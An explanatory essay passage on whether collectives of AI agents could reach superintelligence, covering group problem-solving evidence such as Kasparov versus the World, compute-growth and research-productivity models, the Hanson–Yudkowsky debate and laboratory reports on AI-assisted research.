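A simulated society that produces no new ideas could still be useful for predicting how people would react. A government could try out a tax on a simulated country, or a company could test ten versions of a product on simulated customers before making one. If the predictions were reliable, the simulation's owner would have an advantage that no committee of experts could match.

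The evidence that simulations can predict human behavior is stronger than the evidence that they can invent things, but most of it comes from simulating people in isolation. The 1,052 simulated Americans never interacted with each other. Their results show that a model can predict some of a person's survey answers, but not whether it can predict what will happen after people have argued, copied each other and changed their minds.

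OASIS tested interaction against real events by replaying 198 posts that had spread on Twitter, now X, each among 100 to 700 users. The simulation reproduced fairly well how many people joined in and how broadly the posts spread, with a typical error of about 30%, but the real posts passed through longer chains of people. In a separate test modelled on Reddit, when a comment started with a dislike, agents tended to dislike it too, while real people were more likely to correct it with likes. An error like this can grow with each round, because later agents react to what earlier ones have done.

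Researchers disagree about how far to trust such tools. Park and colleagues cite promising evidence that simulations can sometimes predict the effects of untried measures. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper whose title states that language models can predict the results of social science experiments, and a position paper calling for an end to the field's "validation gap". *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) takes a more direct position in its title. Vezhnevets and colleagues sensibly suggest that the standard of evidence should depend on the use. A simulation that helps a researcher choose which experiment to run first needs much less supporting evidence than one that guides a government's decisions.

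In a convincing test, researchers would publish forecasts in advance, as live forecasting tournaments do, so that the outcomes couldn't be in the model's training data. For example, before a dozen cities introduced a congestion charge, researchers could predict how traffic, shop sales and public support would change in each over the following year. They would compare the simulation's accuracy with that of a statistical model, a panel of good human forecasters, and the same language model asked directly. The comparison with the direct answer would matter most, because a simulation that was no more accurate would add expense without improving the forecast.

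Real people can also react to a forecast. If a government announces that its simulation predicts only mild opposition to a tax, opponents may organise to prove it wrong. The simulation would then need to include the announcement, which might change the prediction.

Even a simulation that passed all these tests wouldn't meet DeepMind's definition of superintelligence by itself, since the definition covers virtually all tasks. It would help its owner plan campaigns, set prices and write laws, but not prove theorems or design drugs.

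## Problems that more minds do not solve

Proving theorems and designing drugs may depend on ideas that no member of a society can have, in which case adding more members like them might be useless. Bostrom illustrates the problem by comparing people with animals. A million chimpanzees working together for a century would presumably get no closer to doing algebra. According to *Superintelligence 5*, he also compared people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it. Ten people who can't recognise faces are no better at it together than one of them alone.

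A collective of roughly human-level agents could likewise face a problem that needs a better mind instead of more minds.

### Companies and their mistakes

Companies are the most familiar example of groups that can do more than their members can alone. AISafety.info, a website that introduces people to AI risk, points out that a company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, has argued that companies still aren't superintelligent in the sense that matters.

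A reader's comment on AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a review of research on groups, sets out the argument, which relies on a property called instrumental efficiency. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you can't think of a better way to achieve its goals than the one it chooses. A modern chess program is roughly like this for a human grandmaster. If the program makes a move that looks like a mistake, the grandmaster should conclude that the move is probably good.

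Nobody has reason to trust that companies are instrumentally efficient. A company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive or abandons a policy that many investors had known for years was a mistake. Those investors could not profit from correcting the mistake, so it persisted. If companies were instrumentally efficient, a customer could get the best nuclear plant design people can imagine just by writing a good enough contract.

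Another reader replied that efficiency is relative, so an institution could be efficient compared with one person but not with a market. Either way, the examples are better evidence about how companies are run than about what collectives can achieve, because somebody knew the better course and the company didn't take it. Better organisation could fix that, but it can't help if nobody knows the better course.

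### Why adding members can fail

Some tasks consist of steps that have to happen in order. AISafety.info points out that no number of people could program an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second per move. Cryptographers have designed such puzzles for computers. To solve one, a computer squares a number, divides by another number and keeps the remainder, then repeats this with the result, perhaps billions of times. Without a secret key, nobody knows how to skip ahead, so a million computers would finish hardly any sooner than one.

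Organisations also react slowly. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target shop, an employee can step in, but no faster than a person acting alone. *Superintelligence 5* notes that the company itself has to think in advance, spending months or years working out procedures and incentives for its staff.

Other tasks may need one mind to understand the whole problem. Suppose a machine has 60 switches and works only if all of them are in the right position. If partly correct settings give no hint, assigning each switch to a different agent doesn't help, because no agent can tell whether its own switch is right. The group can only try combinations. There are about 10¹⁸, so a million agents each testing 1,000 per second could need 36 years. Someone who understood how all the switches affected one another could work out the answer without trying any.

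With only 12 switches, there would be 4,096 combinations, and the group could try them all without understanding the machine. A larger group can therefore make up for a lack of understanding when there are few possibilities or when partial success shows where to look. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about computing power. They say brute-force search fails on virtually every realistic problem, including chess, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently. Most real problems give hints, and people use notes and diagrams to work on problems too large to keep in mind, so tasks like the switches may be rare.

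The hardest problems for a collective are those that require a concept none of its members can form. AISafety.info gives the example of general relativity, which ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent.

A reader of that article replied that many human-level minds, if organised cleverly enough, could emulate a greater one. This is right in principle. People with pencils could carry out the instructions of a chess program by hand and play superb chess, even if none of them knew the rules. If the program needed 10¹⁵ operations to choose a move, a billion people doing one operation per second would take about twelve days. But their skill would come from the program, which somebody would first have to write.

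The history of science offers some evidence about whether more minds produce more great ideas, but it is hard to interpret. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances on four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists rose by about as much, which would mean that the total number of advances hardly changed. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One of them, who had studied graphene, said that simple experiments soon gave way to extremely difficult ones. The lists may also be misleading, because they have room for only so many advances from each period.

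### What small groups can do

AI Impacts reviewed several experiments that compared groups with individuals. Most favoured the groups, but there were exceptions.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Logic, spatial and word problems | Groups of four solved many more, but nobody solved the last two |
| Vocabulary, limericks and crosswords | Groups did better at everything except making crosswords |
| Twenty questions | Groups did better, but larger groups were no better than pairs |
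| Learning a maze | Groups were faster and made fewer wrong moves |
| Estimating weights | Averages were more accurate than individuals, especially in larger groups |
| Detecting lies | Groups used to working together did better than new groups |

A group can beat its typical member more easily than its best one. If each of four people independently has a 30% chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). The group can reach this figure just by recognising a correct answer when a member suggests one. On a single puzzle, it then does exactly as well as the member who solves it, but over a whole quiz it can beat every member, because different people know different answers.

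Marjorie Shaw's 1932 experiment, the first in the table, suggests that groups are good at this kind of checking. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had rejected them. Recognising correct answers doesn't help, though, if no member has any chance of solving the problem.

The crossword result may reflect the need to hold a whole problem in mind. People solving a crossword can work on clues separately and use the crossing letters to check their answers. When people make a crossword, every word has to fit the words that cross it, so one person's change can ruin another's work. This explanation is a guess, and the result comes from a single experiment in 1938.

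### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played White against "the World", a team open to anyone who wanted to vote on Microsoft's website. He moved every other day, and voters then had 18 hours to respond (Krush and Regan, 1999, *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*). The World played whichever move got the most votes.

More than 58,000 people voted at some point during the four-month match, Microsoft (1999) announced, though only about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four coaches, all strong players aged 14 to 19, each recommended a move to the voters. Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, say that 90% to 95% of voters saw only the coaches' moves. The others used a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became regular and respected analysts.

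Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion, became the most important coach. She picked out good ideas from the bulletin board, corresponded with grandmasters, and published a tree of moves and replies so that people wouldn't waste time on moves that others had already refuted. According to Michael Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World*, the World always played the move she recommended from move 10 to move 50.

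Krush found the World's most admired move, its tenth, while looking at positions on a pocket chess set. She showed it to her trainers and studied it for more than a week before proposing it, and it narrowly won the vote. Kasparov called it an important contribution to chess. The grandmaster Jonathan Speelman first proposed the fifteenth move. Alexander Khalifman, who won a world championship during the game, steered Krush towards the sixteenth in an email.

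Kasparov and the World both used computers in their 1999 game. The World obtained a complete analysis of endings in which each player has a king and two queens. *Before Vishy Vs. The World, There Was Kasparov Vs. The World* points out that chess programs were helpful then but far weaker than they are now.

The World's position got worse after move 50, partly because its organisation broke down.

| World's move | What went wrong |
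|---|---|
| 51 | A weaker move narrowly won, and some people claimed to have stuffed the ballot |
| 52 | A move backed by two other coaches beat Krush's by a small majority |
| 54 | The World moved a pawn and reached a lost position, when a queen move would probably have drawn |
| 58 | Krush's advice arrived too late, and voters chose a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly |

The World resigned after Kasparov's 62nd move, with 51% of voters in favor. Getting the advice on time probably wouldn't have led to a draw. In *Garry Kasparov vs. the Rest of the World*, Regan concluded from later computer analysis that Kasparov would have won even against Krush's move.

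Nielsen considers Kasparov's game against the World convincing evidence that large groups can solve creative problems well beyond any member's ability. A chess player who commented on his essay gave most of the credit to Krush and Khalifman. Kasparov was only 300 to 400 rating points above Krush, and slow play took away much of his advantage, because everyone could consult books and move pieces on a board. Playing blindfolded, the commenter could beat players rated 1,000 points below him, but he found them much harder to beat by correspondence. He would have bet on three ordinary grandmasters analysing together to beat Kasparov.

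The game shows that an organised group with plenty of time can trouble a champion for 50 moves, but the group may not have needed thousands of members. Nobody tried the same thing with just Krush and a dozen analysts, without a public vote. That smaller group might have done better, because the vote overruled Krush at a critical moment. An earlier, much less coordinated World team had lost badly to the former champion Anatoly Karpov. This suggests that organisation was important, although the two teams also had different members and opponents.

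In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, one of Kasparov's successors as champion, drew with a team of 143,000, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. The pieces started in an unusual arrangement, and the team again had advisers, according to The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025). The crowd was larger and did better, but by then chess programs were far stronger than any person, so it's hard to know how much of the team's play came from people.

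Chess also suits groups because different people can analyse different moves, and a good reply is often enough to refute a bad idea. Neither game tested whether a group can form a concept that none of its members could form alone.

### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues discuss a possible limit on AI called the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that systems trained mainly on human writing can't get beyond the concepts people already have. Alexander Lerchner, one of those colleagues, formulated the hypothesis. He argues that computation alone can't discover basic new concepts, because discovering them requires an agent with experiences to connect symbols to the physical world. This claim about minds is contentious, but the barrier could exist even if the claim is false, because today's training may not teach models how to form such concepts.

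In one thought experiment, a modern model trains on just as much text as it does now, but all the science in it dates from before Newton and the industrial age. Its proponents think it highly improbable that the model would work out general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. Today's models didn't have to discover ideas such as force because they learnt them from people who had. On this view, rapid progress on tests shows that models are mastering existing knowledge, not that they will surpass human reasoning as quickly.

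The thought experiment is weaker evidence against AI than it seems, because a model limited to what was known in 1600 could fail to work out general relativity simply for lack of measurements. A person from 1600 with a good library couldn't have worked it out either. People took three more centuries, and they needed better telescopes and many measurements as well as new mathematics.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a fairer test, which is whether an AI with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. He said in 2025 that it clearly couldn't yet. Genewein and colleagues think that AI's achievements so far have mostly combined familiar ideas or explored existing frameworks, as when a program finds a surprising move in Go. Recent mathematics is harder to classify, because people had already stated the famous problem that OpenAI says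 its 10,000 agents solved, but a proof can still require new concepts.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that a large collective of AI agents might get far beyond human level even if a barrier to forming concepts from raw observations keeps each agent near it. Whether this is plausible depends on what causes the barrier. If an agent fails to form a concept because it runs out of time or can't consider enough observations at once, other agents could continue its work. But if its training never taught it to draw concepts from raw observations, its copies will have the same gap, and even a million of them may not overcome it.

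Researchers could test this by training a model only on old texts and giving it the results of later experiments without the theories that explained them. They could then compare one copy with a thousand copies that shared an archive and used the same total compute as the single copy. If the thousand copies found the missing theory and the single copy didn't, that would be good evidence for the reply. It may be hard to find enough old text to train a capable model.

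### How a collective might get past its members

Humanity is the best evidence that a collective can acquire concepts its members once lacked. Nobody in 1600 could have explained what an electric field is, but many students now can. Human brains hardly changed in between, and people had no outside teacher. Even Einstein built general relativity on geometry that Bernhard Riemann had developed decades earlier, which his friend Marcel Grossmann helped him find and apply.

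Even when a discovery builds on what came before, somebody still has to make it. Earlier work brought general relativity within Einstein's reach, but perhaps not within an average physicist's. If innovation depends mostly on luck and on combining existing ideas, as the collective-brain account holds, a large number of average minds might eventually have found the theory too.

DeepMind's AGI only matches the median human, while the groups that a superintelligence has to outperform can include people like Einstein. A collective of median-level agents would have to make up for lacking such people through numbers, speed and organisation. But it wouldn't need concepts that are beyond all humans, because the experts it has to outperform couldn't form them either. The animal comparison is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that such a collective could match Bostrom's quality superintelligence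 than to the claim that it could meet DeepMind's definition of superintelligence.

When a task's steps must happen in order, faster agents can finish it sooner. A chain of reasoning that takes a person ten years would take an agent that thinks a hundred times faster about five weeks. But this benefit comes from the agents' speed, not their number, and faster thinking doesn't speed up real-world experiments. It also doesn't resolve Vinge's doubt that a dog's mind, run very fast, would ever reach human insight.

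A collective can also make its members more capable. Developers can train the next model on what a group of agents has discovered, just as AlphaZero's network learnt from the results of its own searches. One copy of the new model might then do alone what previously took thousands of agents. Similarly, students can be taught in a year the calculus that mathematicians took generations to develop.

If developers trained new models on a collective's discoveries over several rounds, it could be hard to say whether the result was a collective or a single superintelligence. If each member became superintelligent, the collective would have led to superintelligence, but it would no longer be an example of a superintelligent group made up of members that aren't. The members might not become superintelligent, because a model might learn the collective's discoveries without getting better at making new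 ones. Developers could test this by giving the old and new models problems that require concepts missing from both models' training data.

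## From the number of agents to a forecast

How soon a collective of agents could surpass its members depends partly on how many members it can have. Running more agents takes only hardware and electricity, so forecasters estimate the future number of agents from the growth of computing power.

### From computing power to a population

Genewein and colleagues multiply three growth rates to estimate the growth of what they call effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software that uses it. Hardware does about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year. Investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together these give 11.25-fold growth a year, which they round down to tenfold.

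Suppose AGI is so expensive at first that the world can run only 1,000 copies. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as in an example from Genewein and colleagues, there will be 10,000 copies after one year and 100 million after five. They already consider 100 million human-level systems a form of ASI.

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate a faster rate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They multiply the growth of effective training compute (tenfold a year) by the growth of compute for running models (2.5-fold a year), and conclude that AI cognitive labour grows about 25-fold a year. The number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year. At 25-fold a year, 1,000 agents would become the equivalent of nearly ten billion after five years, about a hundred times as many as in the DeepMind example. But the estimate probably describes total work better than headcount,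 since more training makes a model better as well as cheaper to use.

The growth rate for hardware is the least doubtful of the three, because it has held for about six decades. Investment is harder to extrapolate. If it grew 2.5-fold a year for five years, it would multiply by 98. Companies that spent $500 billion on AI hardware this year would have to spend $49 trillion five years from now, more than the United States currently produces in a year.

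The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, compares this with the fastest growth of other technologies, which was 1.5-fold a year for solar installation, twofold for mobile phone adoption and 3.3-fold for human genome sequencing. The paper nevertheless describes five more years at recent rates as plausible. If investment stopped growing, Genewein and colleagues' other two factors would give about fourfold growth a year, and 1,000 agents would become about a million after five years instead of 100 million.

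Estimates of algorithmic progress vary the most. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists figures from 1.5-fold a year for the initial training of small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. Over five years, the lowest rate makes algorithms about eight times as efficient and the highest makes them 100,000 times as efficient. These figures are for training, while the number of agents depends on the cost of running them. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate of about threefold a year for running openly available models. Prices have fallen faster, but partly because companies compete for customers.

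The calculation also assumes that agents don't need more compute as their work gets harder. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that much useful work may require larger models, especially where agents compete, as attackers and defenders do in computer security. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year, but the amount a competitive agent needs grows fourfold. The number of such agents then grows only 2.5-fold a year, from 1,000 to about 98,000 after five years. The same compute could run 100 million copies of the original model, but these might be useless for the work that matters most. Companies may also use much of the new compute to train models and run simulations, which would leave less for agents.

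### What another researcher adds

Even if 100 million agents exist, they won't necessarily do 100,000 times as much research as 1,000 agents. Economists often describe research with a simple growth model, where A is the level of knowledge or technology and L is the number of researchers:

growth rate of A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

θ is a constant. β measures how quickly further progress gets harder as knowledge grows. λ is the parallelisation exponent, which measures how much the field gains from having more researchers at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, they get in each other's way, for example because two teams pursue the same idea without knowing it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter for this reason.

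If λ is 0.5, 10,000 times as many researchers produce only 100 times as much, because 10,000^0.5 is 100. The original researchers could achieve the same by working 100 times as fast, if their experiments sped up too.

| λ | Output with 10,000 times the researchers | Output with 100,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 316 times |
| 0.7 | 631 times | 3,162 times |
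| 1 | 10,000 times | 100,000 times |

The last column corresponds to growth from 1,000 agents to 100 million. A forecaster who is unsure whether λ is 0.3 or 0.7 is therefore unsure whether this growth would speed up research about 30 times or 3,000 times.

λ describes a whole field, whose members can choose different problems, so Amdahl's law and the multi-agent scaling laws, which concern a team on a given task, don't determine its value. There seems to be no direct estimate of λ for AI agents. It could be lower than for people, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. It could also be higher, because agents can check a shared record of everything the others have tried before they start.

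### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied how many researchers it takes to sustain Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips. Genewein and colleagues report the paper's estimate that it takes about 18 times as many as in the 1970s.

This allows a rough estimate of β. If computation per dollar improved 1.5-fold a year for forty years, it improved about 11 million times. Because the growth rate stayed the same, the extra researchers must have just made up for the extra difficulty, so 18^λ = 11,000,000^β, and β is about 0.18 times λ. Chip research therefore got only slightly harder with each improvement.

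Genewein and colleagues argue that AI could supply the extra researchers quickly. At tenfold growth a year, it would take about 15 months to get 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same money. They add that the calculation should strictly exclude growth in investment, which would lengthen the time to about two years. They conclude that ideas becoming harder to find may slow progress only slightly. This conclusion assumes that an extra AI copy adds as much as an extra person.

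Artificial researchers could also improve the technology that determines their number. Suppose hardware stays fixed, and let A be the efficiency of AI software. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many agents, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β). Each improvement therefore makes the next one come faster if λ is larger than β, but if λ is smaller, progress slows down even though the number of researchers keeps rising.

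A small difference in β can determine which of these happens. With λ at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 7% if β is 0.4 and lowers it by 7% if β is 0.6.

Forecasters often express this as the ratio λ/β, called the return to research, which has to be above 1 for progress to accelerate. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden) puts this ratio between 0.4 and 3.6 for AI software, with a median of 1.2, and gives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate.

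Such a wide range is understandable, because estimates of algorithmic progress also vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues show that if research grows steadily, its return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose effort triples every year. If algorithmic efficiency also triples, the return is 1. The lowest estimate of algorithmic progress gives a return of 0.37, and the highest gives 2.1. We therefore can't tell from the existing measurements whether software could improve itself at an accelerating rate.

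### Waiting for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If a laboratory has enough computing power to run 100 large experiments a month and one in ten succeeds, choosing experiments perfectly would give it ten times as many successes. After that, more researchers wouldn't help unless they found a way to learn the same things from smaller experiments.

Researchers can substitute for computing power if careful thought reduces the number of experiments needed. If the two are strong complements, a shortage of either one holds up progress. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, a huge increase in researchers can make up for fixed computing power, and the earlier condition for acceleration (λ larger than β) still applies. If σ is below 1, fixed computing power puts an upper limit on research output, however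 many researchers there are. Progress can then accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as knowledge grows, which would make β negative.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during these years. If the companies responded by buying far more computing power per researcher, that suggests computing power and researchers are substitutes.

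This method gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ, well above 1. Whitfill and Wu then accounted for the need for experiments to grow along with the best models, since researchers would learn little about a 2024 model from a test that was just large enough to be informative in 2018. When they used the number of experiments near the size of the best models instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

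One version of the model therefore allows an explosion driven by software alone, and the other practically rules it out. The second version seems more realistic because it accounts for larger models needing larger experiments, but it relies more heavily on poor data. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the result if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over the decade, the second version's estimate could be badly wrong.

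Agents might also learn more from small experiments. If researchers can reliably predict a large model's behaviour from a model a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand small tests with the compute needed for one large test. Better prediction would ease the shortage of experiments, and it depends more on the agents' skill than on their number.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar distinction between skill and number. Its model divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. Better technology gets more AI research out of the same computing power and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks are complements, so a laboratory can't make up for a neglected task by doing more of another. Running more copies of an agent helps only with tasks it can already do. If people still have to decide which results to trust,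 a million more agents may just give them a longer queue to check. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which could slow progress further.

### One system or a whole economy

If research does accelerate, the gains could go to one system or spread across many. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for.

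Hanson expected growth to spread through an economy of many minds. He thought the minds would probably be emulations of human brains, and in *The Age of Em* (2016) he described a society in which they work, trade and specialise. He argued that farming and industry had both greatly accelerated growth without letting one small group outgrow everyone else put together. In his view, most progress consists of many small innovations made in different places, so a team that tried to make them all itself would fall behind teams that copied and traded them.

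Yudkowsky expected one system to pull ahead. He argued that farming and industry left human brains unchanged, while an AI could improve its own ability to make improvements. Human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet humans have far more power over the world, so a few changes to a mind's design might have enormous effects. He also doubted that AI systems could easily trade their improvements, since a part that works well in one design may be useless in another.

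The growth model shows how a small lead can become a large one. If two developers both grow at the same steady rate, one that starts 8% ahead will stay 8% ahead. But if each developer's growth rate is proportional to the ability of its current system, the lead widens. Taken literally, the model then makes ability infinite after a finite time, say 12 months for the leader and 13 for its rival. The leader again starts 8% ahead, but its system is twice as able as its rival's after 11 months and 11 times as able three days before the end of the twelfth.

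The same numbers apply to a rival that copies everything the leader does one month later. So the spread of innovations that Hanson points to would keep developers close together only if it sped up as progress did. But no real system could follow this curve for long, because it would run short of computing power, experiments or something else. Yudkowsky's scenario requires the acceleration to last long enough inside one project to leave the others behind.

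Both sides can cite later events. Language models needed enormous amounts of human writing and computing power, and several companies have built comparable ones, much as Hanson would have expected. In 2017 Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero. It had a simple design and became superhuman at Go within days, without using human games. Hanson replied that success in one narrow game was weak evidence about general intelligence.

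Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky described a company that runs millions of private copies of its own model. Such a company would have many workers, like Hanson's economy, but could keep their discoveries to itself, as Yudkowsky's single project would. If collective superintelligence arises this way, it could be spread across many agents and still belong to one owner.

### What the laboratories report

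Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. The company also found no sustained twofold acceleration.

These findings are compatible, because if agents finished 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work overall would go only 1.35 times as fast. Neither finding is independent, because Anthropic was measuring itself and used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. Outsiders would need to see samples of the work to know whether "led" means that Claude chose the direction or just carried out most of a plan.

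Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the improvement of AI by AI can yet sustain itself. Cunningham works at METR, and most of the others are at universities. They quote the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Their answer is that it depends on the strength of a loop with three parts:

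1. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient, by an amount that depends on the return to research.
2. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable.
3. More capable AI adds to the research effort.

Progress accelerates without growth in other inputs only if the product of the three parts' strengths exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive to reach that threshold. They roughly estimate, from reports of how much AI helps engineers, that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

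By that estimate, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs for a self-sustaining acceleration. If the strengths stayed constant, it would still eventually make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast as they would without it (1/(1 − 0.6)). But progress would slow down if computing power and human effort stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been getting stronger recently, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The 15% and the 9% are both uncertain enough that the comparison could easily change.

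An acceleration might also be temporary. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and agents can improve only one of them. Even if they made that process a million times as efficient, the total cost would fall only by about half. Agents may be best at the parts of AI research where a computer can check the results quickly, such as making existing code run faster. Cunningham and colleagues consider it possible that AI will improve much more at this kind of work than at most other things people do. Such an AI would not meet DeepMind's definition of ASI.

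Higher revenue could strengthen the loop, since a company with better AI can earn more and buy more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to work more slowly than software improvements. Growth in investment therefore depends partly on the rest of the forecast. If agents turn out to be less useful than investors hope, there will be less money for running additional ones.

Better data could narrow many of these uncertainties without revealing trade secrets. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also ask how much computing power companies use to run models that do research, which would show roughly how large the artificial research workforce already is. They found no public data on this use of computing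 power.
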